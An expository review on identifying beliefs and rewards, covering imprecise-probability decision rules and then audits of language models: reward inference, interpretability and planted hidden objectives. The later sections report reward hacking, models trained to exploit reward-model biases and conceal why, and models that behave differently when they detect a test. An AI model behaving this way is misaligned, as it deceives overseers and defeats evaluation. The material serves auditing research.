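E-admissibility can distinguish any two sets. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, construct a menu of options that tests whether a given distribution belongs to the agent's set. To test whether the set includes a probability of 0.4 for some event, we can offer a sure 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and a bet that pays 2/3 if it doesn't. All three are worth 0.4 if the probability is 0.4, but at any other probability one of the bets is worth more. The rule therefore allows the sure payment only if 0.4 is in the set. Since such a menu exists for every distribution, each set is the only one in its equivalence class, and there is no larger equivalent set to choose.

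Sets with gaps can also express beliefs, such as independence, that mixtures of their members do not. Suppose two machines break down independently with the same probability, either 0.2 or 0.6. In an equal mixture of these two distributions, each machine breaks down with probability 0.4 and both do with probability (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.2. Learning that one machine has broken down therefore raises the probability for the other from 0.4 to 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues object to convex sets because this dependence can make information about one event valuable in decisions that depend only on another.

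Under other rules, adding mixtures leaves the agent's choices unchanged, but the last step of the infra-Bayesian completion can change them. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest values. With equal weights, the bet on the event scores 0.4, the bet against it 0.6 and the sure payment 0.55, so the agent bets against the event. Adding the mixtures changes neither the lowest nor the highest values. If we then add the pair (0.6, 0.4; 0.3) from the earlier table, no worst case changes, but the highest value of the sure payment rises to 0.85 and its score to 0.70. The bet on the event now scores 0.55 and the bet against it still scores 0.6, so the agent takes the sure payment. In the fully completed set, every option's highest value is infinite, so Hurwicz's rule cannot rank the options. If we had started from a credal set, keeping only the minimal points would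 restore the original ranking. But if the original hypothesis had included the added pair, keeping only the minimal points would permanently discard that pair.

The following table summarises whether each step can change the options that a rule allows:

| Rule | Limit points | Mixtures | Pairs that are never worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No | No | No |
| Hurwicz | No | No | Yes |
| Maximality | Yes | No | Yes |
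| E-admissibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the largest set would tell an observer

An observer who wrongly assumes maximin may still find a set that predicts an agent's choices, but that set need not describe the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent's probabilities for an event run from 0.2 to 0.6, and it uses Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 3/4 on the lowest value. It values a bet of 1 on the event at 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, and a bet of 1 against it at 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. A maximin agent with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5 gives the same values, as does a Hurwicz agent with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7 and a weight of 2/3. All three agree on every bet on this event, whatever the payoffs, so the observer would report the interval from 0.3 to 0.5 in each case. That interval is the largest set that fits these choices under maximin, but it is smaller than the sets the two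 Hurwicz agents use.

The difference matters when the agents learn something. Suppose a reliable source tells them that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.3, and they discard every value outside this range. The maximin agent keeps only 0.3 and still values the bet on the event at 0.3. The first Hurwicz agent keeps the whole range and now values the bet at 0.225.

The worst-case rule described earlier for planning with unknown rewards, which minimises the largest possible loss or regret, can be mistaken for a belief in a similar way. In the example with the sure 0.55 and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the largest regret is 0.6 for the bet on the event, 0.2 for the bet against it and 0.25 for the sure payment, so an agent that minimises its largest regret bets against the event. A maximin agent would do the same if its hypothesis contained the pairs (0.2, 0.8; 0) and (0.6, 0.4; 0.2), which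 give the three options worst-case values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.55. The constant 0.2 in the second pair offsets the difference between the best option's value in the two cases, 0.8 and 0.6, and does not represent anything the regret-minimising agent believes. It may therefore have to change if the available options change.

Observers can test for maximin before they interpret a set, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms restrict which choices a maximin agent can make. Suppose the Hurwicz agent with a weight of 3/4 on the worst case has no idea which of three outcomes will happen, so it considers every distribution over them. It values a bet of 1 on any one outcome at 0.25. But it values an equal mixture of bets on two outcomes, which pays 0.5 if either happens, at only 0.125. This violates uncertainty aversion, so no set could make the agent's choices fit maximin. With only two outcomes, the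 same agent would pass the test.

Even choices that fit maximin may have another cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people make Ellsberg's choices because they suspect that whoever offers a bet has an advantage. Someone with an ordinary probability distribution could have this suspicion. An observer could test for it by letting the person choose the winning colour, which would remove much of the other side's chance to cheat.

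Observers could learn more about an agent's set if the agent could decline to express a preference. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives axioms under which one set of distributions determines two kinds of preference. The agent "objectively" prefers an option if it is at least as good under every distribution, and "subjectively" prefers the option whose lowest expected value across the set is higher. Objective preferences don't depend on how the agent handles disagreement within its set. If the Hurwicz agent expressed only objective preferences, it would prefer the bet on the event to sure payments of up to 0.2, and would prefer sure payments of 0.6 or more to the bet. It would express no preference between these amounts, so the observer could identify the true interval.

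The observer would have to distinguish this lack of preference from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between the bet and a sure 0.4 should prefer a sure 0.41 to the bet, while an agent that lacks a preference should still lack one at 0.41. An agent that must always choose one of the options doesn't provide this evidence.

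## What do behavioural audits of language models recover?

Behavioural audits recover how training changed a language model's outputs on the tested prompts. Most compare the model with an earlier version and infer a reward function that would explain the change. When researchers already knew the reward used in training, the inferred reward often ranked outputs similarly. But many reward functions fit the same outputs, so each method also needs a rule for choosing one, and some of the inferred reward's apparent precision comes from that rule.

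### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) audited models that they had trained themselves, so they already knew what the training rewarded. They used reinforcement learning to train an "expert" version of a baseline model, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward and a penalty for moving too far from the baseline. Both versions then continued prompts from a collection of about 99,000 text openings, writing about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time. Each prompt gives a pair of outputs, o⁺ from the expert and o⁻ from the baseline. The aim of the audit is to infer the reward from these pairs.

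Each output counts as a single decision with no later consequences. The reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the text,

R(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + … + θ_dφ_d(o),

where the features φ are averages of the numbers with which the language model represents the text's tokens. Only the weights θ are unknown. Bou and colleagues treat the expert's output as the preferred one in each pair and use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for noisy comparisons:

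P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)])).

They fix the constant α in advance. Each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and the same variance. Updating this prior on all the pairs gives a posterior over the weights, and so over rewards. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so they approximate it with the closest distribution in which the weights are independent and normal.

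The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The inferred reward was higher for the expert's output in 75% of pairs with Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and 77% with Llama 3.1 (8 billion). A randomly chosen harmless text scored higher than a randomly chosen toxic one 83% of the time with the smaller of these two models and 92% with the larger. In a second task, where the known reward came from a model of helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the expert's output in 73% of pairs with both models.

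If toxicity were a yes-or-no property, it could not explain an accuracy of 75%. On a set of high-risk prompts, at most 26% of the baseline models' continuations were toxic, and almost none of the experts' were. A reward that detected only this difference would be right on the pairs with a toxic baseline continuation and on half of the rest by chance, for an accuracy of about 63%. The inferred reward must therefore also use something else, but the accuracy doesn't show whether that is finer gradations of the classifier's score or other changes that came with the training, such as changes in style.

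### Does a narrower posterior mean less ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five rounds, and the posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. This measure fell in every round. On the 1-billion-parameter model, a five-round run ended at −897 and a single-round run at −196, with nearly the same accuracy (75% and 76%). They conclude that the rounds make the reward more identifiable.

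A difference of 701 in the log-determinant makes the posterior's volume enormously smaller, but only because there are so many weights. This model represents each token with 2,048 numbers, so the typical standard deviation of a weight falls by about 16%.

Dividing the data into rounds cannot itself reduce the ambiguity. The exact posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of each pair, and this product is the same however we group the pairs. If the single round used the same pairs as the five rounds, the gap between −196 and −897 comes entirely from the approximation, which had 3,000 optimisation steps in one case and 15,000 in the other. If it used fewer pairs, the gap may just reflect the extra data.

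The approximation can also show narrowing that hasn't happened. Suppose that a reward deducts a points for each insult and b points for each swear word, and that the outputs in every pair differ by as many insults as swear words. The data are then evidence only about a + b. If a and b each have a prior variance of 1 and the data determine a + b to within about 0.1, the standard deviation of a − b should stay at its prior value of 1.41. But the closest distribution with independent weights gives a and b standard deviations of 0.1 each, which implies only 0.14 for a − b. The log-determinant falls to −9.2 instead of the correct −5.3, which wrongly suggests that the audit measured both penalties.

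The log-determinant also covers only rewards that the features can express. For example, R(o) does not depend on the prompt, so it cannot represent a policy of swearing only at users who swear first. The posterior can become very narrow around the best reward of the permitted form even if the true reward has a different form. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums of fixed features are too restrictive for complex behaviour, and that poor features can make the reward harder to identify.

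### Warning signals

The posterior can also indicate where the inferred reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues split the uncertainty about a judgement into the noise that would remain if the reward were known and the disagreement between plausible rewards. They measure this disagreement by how much the judgement would reveal about the weights.

The test was to insert irrelevant keywords into some prompts and check whether the audit flagged the outputs. The variance of R(o) across the posterior was higher for an output from a prompt with inserted keywords than for one from a prompt without them 86% to 88% of the time. The mean reward distinguished the two 63% to 71% of the time, and the toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance.

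The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. They take this as a sign that the method reliably detects unfamiliar inputs, but much of the correlation follows from the formula. With independent weights, the variance of R(o) is

σ₁²φ₁(o)² + σ₂²φ₂(o)² + … + σ_d²φ_d(o)²,

and the features average zero over the training texts. Even if every weight were equally uncertain, texts with unusual features would have the largest variance. This makes the variance a useful alarm for unusual text. It is less useful against a shortcut that runs through all the training data, such as treating swear words as a sign of insults, because the texts that encourage this shortcut are not unusual.

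### Retraining on the inferred reward

In the last stage, Bou and colleagues retrain the baseline model on the inferred reward and compare the result with a model trained on the classifier's score. Training needs a single reward, so they replace the posterior with its mean. Taking the mean is a selection rule, and its result depends on the prior where the data provide no evidence, as it did for the average rewards used in planning. If the data show that a + b is 2 in the insult example, the mean deducts about 1 for an insult and 1 for a swear word, although the true penalties could be 2 and 0.

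Retraining with the mean from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Retraining with the means from rounds 2 to 5 produced fluent outputs and reduced toxicity about as much as retraining with the true reward.

This test adds evidence because training searches for high-scoring text, including text that neither model had written before. It can expose a reward that is badly wrong outside the original data, as it did after the first round. But passing the test cannot identify the true reward among several equivalent ones, since they all produce the same model. Penalties of 1 each for insults and swear words have the same effect on training as penalties of 2 and 0, as long as the two keep occurring together in the model's text. The two rewards give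 different scores to a text that contains swearing at a broken printer but no insults, so the test would have to include such texts to distinguish them.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends describing all the rewards that fit a model's behaviour and using them to bound the probability of harmful actions in new conditions. An auditor could start by drawing several rewards from a posterior like Bou and colleagues', retraining a model on each and reporting where the models disagree. But the independent weights would hide some of the disagreement. In the insult example, nearly all the draws would have both penalties close to 1.

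### Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning

The same research group tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on difficult pairs. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) define a "failure" as a pair that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their reward is the sum of two parts, one that learns from all pairs and one that learns only from failures, under a stricter requirement. In the maximum-margin version, R(o⁺) should exceed R(o⁻) by at least M in ordinary pairs and by a larger margin, M′, in failures. They prove that the stricter requirement shrinks the set of acceptable rewards, and conclude that it reduces ambiguity.

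The smaller set still contains every ranking of outputs that the larger one did. If a reward satisfies all the requirements with margin M, multiplying it by M′/M gives a reward that satisfies the stricter requirements with margin M′ and ranks all outputs the same way. If the size of the weights were also limited, the larger margin could exclude some rankings. But the true ranking could be among them, because outputs that are almost equally good may score almost equally.

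Patel and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 pairs for each family of small models, again with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They measured how well the inferred reward classified texts by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. They also measured its distance from the true reward with a simplified form of STARC, which removes differences in scale and shift. These are the results for a model with 410 million parameters:

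| Method | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin, with true labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin, without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

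According to the paper's text, the label-free method has the smallest distance from the true reward, but in the paper's table the two label-free versions have the largest distances. These two versions are the best at sorting texts into toxic and harmless but the worst at matching the true reward's values. The versions closest to the true reward find failures using true toxicity labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have.

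Models retrained on failure-aware rewards produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard rewards and 4% for the true reward. But when few pairs in the data contrasted a toxic output with a harmless one, all the methods recovered the true reward less accurately, and the failure-aware method could do worse than the standard ones.

### IR3

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, need only samples from the two models, and begin with the kind of formula that Mu and colleagues used for training that penalises departures from a reference policy:

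π_E(o|p) ∝ π₀(o|p) exp(R(p,o)/β).

π₀ is the baseline, π_E the trained model, p the prompt and β the strength of the penalty. To estimate R, Beigi and colleagues train a neural network to distinguish one response by the trained model from four by the baseline, all to the same prompt. With one baseline response instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which explains why treating the trained model's output as preferred can work.

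They prove that the responses determine the reward up to an added amount that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. This is a small equivalence class, but it is small because of the assumed formula. Rearranging the formula gives

R(p,o)/β = log( π_E(o|p) / π₀(o|p) ) + a term that depends only on p.

The log ratio exists for any two models that can produce the same outputs, even if one was trained to copy a novel without any reward. Like the logarithm of the policy in earlier sections, it is a canonical form that assigns higher reward to whatever the model now does more often. It matches the training reward, up to scale and the prompt term, only if training maximised a reward with exactly this penalty and ran to completion.

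The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the baseline and five existing reward models, one at a time, as the true reward. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones and agreed with them on 84% to 88% of comparisons between two responses. Beigi and colleagues then retrained the baseline on each recovered reward. A GPT-4 judge preferred the retrained model's outputs to the original expert's 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

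Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without estimating a separate reward, reproduced the expert slightly better, with 49.6% against 48.1%. Reproducing a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an audit has found the reward behind it.

The recovered reward can still be useful. Beigi and colleagues split it into simpler features and identified those that contributed unusually much to known examples of reward hacking. A model retrained with a penalty on these features refused 8% of harmless requests, down from 23%, and still refused about 91% of harmful ones. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it is poorly suited to finding problems that nobody has anticipated.

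Patel et al. and Beigi et al. both test whether their methods recover the reward used in training, but they use different models and measures, so their scores do not show which method comes closer. A model trained on a toxicity classifier's score may have learned to avoid a list of words. If its outputs are the same as those of a model that avoids toxicity, neither method can distinguish the two.

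### Objectives in plain language

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) expresses the reward as a short weighted list of objectives in words. A language model examines how outputs changed between saved versions of the model under study and proposes objectives. The method then adds the objective that best explains the part of the reward the list doesn't yet cover. Because it needs the saved versions and the reward scores, it is more a way of interpreting a reward signal than an audit of outputs.

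In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues planted three objectives, then trained a new model on the list of objectives their method discovered. The new model earned over 90% as much of the planted reward as a model trained directly on that reward. This is another retraining test, so a list that differed from the planted one could also have scored well.

They also examined a reward model meant to promote helpfulness. In 20 of 34 trials, the list included an objective that a language model judge flagged as misaligned. One list gave weights of 0.35 to clearer practical advice, 0.27 to longer responses and 0.08 to greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. Choosing from 15 prewritten objectives revealed a misaligned one in 15 trials. The new method did better, but an auditor who ran it only once could easily have missed the problem.

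### Models that respond to signs of a test

All these methods assume that a model's outputs in the audit are representative of its behaviour elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that can respond to signs of being evaluated, and uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for observational equivalence between hypotheses about a model's alignment. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

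- The tester observes the model in only a finite set of possible interactions.
- The hypotheses under consideration include models whose behaviour depends on signals correlated with the test.
- Two of these hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout the test and different behaviour in some interactions outside it.

Under these assumptions, the two hypotheses agree on every response in the test, so they give every transcript the same probability. No such test can distinguish them, so passing it identifies only a class of policies.

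The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and finite testing would leave the same gap even if models could not detect tests. But test signals affect which further tests would help. If a model behaves differently whenever it detects these signals, more prompts containing them reveal nothing new, while prompts that look like ordinary use might.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains lava. Guardrails are always visible in the tests but only half the time in later use. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. In later use, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48%. The paper also shows that a real language model can comply perfectly when there is an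 explicit sign that it is being evaluated and follow a different policy when there isn't.

The paper also bounds how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let V be the largest possible difference in the probability of any set of actions, and let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, in natural units. If testing and use are equally likely, then

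V ≤ √(2I).

For example, if the model's only clue is right 60% of the time in both situations, I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.2. With a clue that is right 90% of the time, the bound on V rises to 0.86. The bound covers everything the model observes, so a test whose questions differ from those of real users provides a clue even if nothing in it mentions testing.

Santos-Grueiro argues that verifying alignment in general would take evidence beyond a model's inputs and outputs. However, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, and an automated auditor did best with tools that don't look inside the model.

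## Can evidence from inside a model decide between equivalent hypotheses?

Internal evidence can separate hypotheses that predict the same outputs if they make different predictions about how the system produces them. A lookup table and a simulation can lead a robot to the same choices, but an engineer who can edit the software could tell which one the robot uses, because changing one table entry alters one choice, while changing the simulated chance of reaching the dock alters the choices for many goals at once. Internal readings and edits are additional observations, so they can split equivalence classes just as richer rewards do.

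Evidence from inside a model cannot resolve some ambiguities. For example, two reward functions that differ by potential shaping produce the same policy. If a network stores only that policy, inspecting the network will not show which reward function to attribute to it.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports a blind test of whether auditors could find an objective planted in a language model. Samuel Marks and co-authors invented 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's responses during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even for dishes where it doesn't belong. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have all 52 biases, and trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why.

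One hypothesis is that the model learned the planted objective, which was to do whatever reward models rate highly. A rival hypothesis is that it learned only 47 separate habits. Both predict the same behaviour on the 47 biases used in training, but only the first predicts that the model will also exploit the five left out. The model did exploit biases left out of its training, which supports the first hypothesis. This test was purely behavioural, and the researchers could run it because they already knew what to look for.

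Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. The main difference in their access was that only three had a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed.

The teams chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own character, and wrote the opening words of supposedly private notes for it to continue. Some also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into "features" that are easier to interpret. The breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described the biases. One researcher on the fastest team found them in 90 minutes by giving the model a prompt about an AI with concerning behaviours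 and looking through the features that became active.

The researchers later found that searching the training data for texts similar to the prompt worked as well as this method, which had seemed to read the model's hidden knowledge. The omelette test gave better evidence that looking inside the model is useful. Searching for texts similar to a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, its active features included some for reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate, which a simple preference for chocolate would not explain.

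Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since this was one experiment with four teams. Real training data may also lack a small set of documents that explains a model's faults. In this experiment, such a set existed and had left obvious traces. When the model generated text from an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs contained information about the biases.

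### Planted objectives in 2026

An audit of the same model can succeed without the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions. Automated auditors with this tool found the cause of the planted behaviour more effectively than auditors using other tools, and could do so without the data. The descriptions often get details wrong. For a text about a dynasty, one might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur in the descriptions for neighbouring words.

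*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tests whether the features that an audit finds produce the behaviour. The study used two models, each with three planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional brand of dessert. Suppressing the associated features reduced the rate of the planted behaviour from 1.000 to 0.000 on average. However, the study found these features by comparing prompts that trigger the objective with prompts that don't, and an auditor searching for an unknown objective wouldn't know which prompts trigger it. Suppressing a feature for the dessert would also stop the advertising whether the model had a goal of selling it or just a habit of mentioning it.

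Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated auditor one extra tool at a time and counted how often any of its ten guesses matched the planted behaviour. The best tool made the model continue a wide range of raw texts, without looking inside it, and raised the rate from 35.5% with ordinary chat alone to 58.0%. Tools that use internals raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often misled the auditor by making them admit to faults they did not have.

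In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. They varied whether a model explained its rule correctly, gave no explanation or confidently described a different rule. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that examined the model's internals. When explanations were missing or false, tools that measure how sensitive a decision is to each part of the input improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit, because their readings mostly reflected what the input contained rather than what the decision depended on.

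The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues used seven training methods to give small models the same harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training until the models showed each quirk about equally often, but tools that examine a model's internals still revealed a quirk much more easily in some models than in others. The quirks were often hardest to find in models that acquired them during a normal stage of training or by imitating another model's outputs. An auditor who looks inside a model and finds no hidden objective therefore has only weak evidence that there isn't one.

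All these planted objectives affect some of the model's outputs, so the right prompts could have exposed them too. The audits show that internal evidence can help an auditor find those prompts, or the relevant training documents, but the audits do not test hypotheses that agree on every possible output.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Explanations of a model's internals can also be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations of a tiny network pass the usual tests. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. An explanation consisted of an algorithm made of logic gates and a mapping from each step to the parts of the network that carry it out.

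An even smaller network shows how two explanations can compete. Let the inputs a and b be 0 or 1, and let two hidden units compute

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = max(0, 2(a + b) − 1).

The output is 3h₁ − 2h₂, where 1 or more counts as true and 0 or less as false.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both true | 2 | 3 | 0 |

On one reading, h₁ represents "at least one input is true" (any value of 1 or more) and h₂ represents "both inputs are true" (only the value 3). The network then computes "at least one, but not both". On another reading, h₁ represents "both inputs are true" (only the value 2) and h₂ represents "at least one input is true" (any value of 1 or more). Both readings fit every row of the table.

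An intervention can decide between the two readings. Suppose both inputs are true and we change h₁ from 2 to 1. On the first reading, "at least one" is still true, so the output should stay false. On the second, "both" has become false, so the output should become true. The actual output is 3 − 6 = −3, which is false, so the second reading is wrong.

Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies for finding explanations. In the first, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right output for every input when the rest is removed. They then assigned the circuit's units logic gates consistent with their activations. In the XOR network, they found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 sets of gates each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

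The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that could carry it out. The researcher tests each possible placement with a series of interventions like the one above, replacing an intermediate value in the algorithm, and the matching activations in the network, with those from another input. A placement passes if the algorithm and the network give the same output every time. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms in this example. Both passed, with a combined total of 159 different placements in the network. Interventions on the internals can therefore fail to rule out many explanations, even though a single intervention was enough in the smaller network.

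The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These networks are all tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over, but say someone would have to show why it disappears.

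Verbal descriptions of activations have a similar ambiguity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a private code could score as well as a true description. To get readable text, they first train the describing model on summaries and then penalise it for drifting from ordinary language. These steps act as a selection rule, so a description's readability is not evidence that it is correct.

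### Stricter criteria and tests by prediction

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If every explanation that passes the tests predicts the same effect from a change the auditor wants to make, the auditor can use any of them. If their predictions differ, the auditor can report just what the explanations have in common, as an essential graph does for equivalent causal models.

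Researchers who want a single explanation can adopt stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not leave a unique explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They consider it more promising to require that an explanation cover every part of the network and give a causal reason for ignoring the parts it leaves out. They also suggest combining several independent tests.

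Another approach is to judge explanations by the predictions they support. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. This supports the explanation that the names caused the mistake.

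Karvonen and colleagues then had other language models predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions, did not improve these predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

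Karvonen and colleagues think that planted objectives are easier to detect because they add out-of-place material, such as thoughts about reward models during a recipe. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already visible in the prompt. The predictors in their experiment could not edit activations, so the results are not evidence against interventions like those in the omelette test.

Tests based on predicting outputs also have a built-in limit. Zhong and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor, an internal tool can improve accuracy by at most

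√(I/2),

where I is the mutual information between the tool's reading and the model's answer to a new input, given that input and everything the auditor has already learned from the model's outputs and explanations. If the auditor already knows how the model answers every possible input, I is zero. Such tests therefore cannot favour one of two hypotheses that agree on all outputs. To separate those, the auditor has to predict what will happen after a change to the internals, as with h₁ in the small network.

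### Natural latents

Even if two models have different internal variables, some concepts may have to appear in both. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his could work out the value of hers. If both latents fully explain the connection between the observations, Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers satisfies two conditions:

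- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, suppose two cameras photograph the robot at the same moment. Each photo shows whether the robot is in the hall or at the dock, and everything else in the photos is unrelated noise. The robot's location satisfies both conditions. Bob might use a latent that combines the location with the battery charge, or the whole first photo, but we could determine the location from either. If his latent did not determine the location, we could still use one photo to predict the location shown in the other. The photos would then not be independent given his latent, so the latent would not fully explain their connection.

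The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob can use either photo as his latent. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if each photo determines it on its own.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is called natural. Any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values. A natural latent is the largest variable that can be determined from each observation alone, and the smallest that explains the connection between the observations. Both agents can therefore choose it as the canonical latent without consulting each other, provided they divide the world into the same observations.

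Real examples usually satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The side that comes up more often is nearly always the same in both batches. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority side in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem implies that any latent that makes the batches independent, such as the coin's bias, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

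Many useful concepts don't qualify. In the building log, the chime and the light are independent once we know whether the robot docked, so docking satisfies mediation. But a chime indicates a docking only 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the robot docked. Docking therefore fails redundancy. Another analyst could explain the connection between the chime and the light without docking, for example by using the chime itself as the latent.

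Levine mentions Eisenstat's theory of condensation as another approach to the same problem. The theory is about how an agent's concepts form from the state it uses to make predictions.

These results give an auditor reason to expect some concepts to be shared. Temperature, for example, is approximately a natural latent for two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. If an AI system predicts both parts correctly and its internal variables explain how the parts are connected, those variables must contain nearly all the information about the temperature. The theorem doesn't show where in the network this information is or how to decode it. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

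The theorem also does not cover what the agent values. Letcher and colleagues' two driving agents had different goals but nearly the same world model. Similarly, a robot that wants to be at the dock and one that wants to avoid it could each have an internal variable for its location. An auditor who found that variable would know that the robot distinguishes the dock from the hall, but not which one it prefers.
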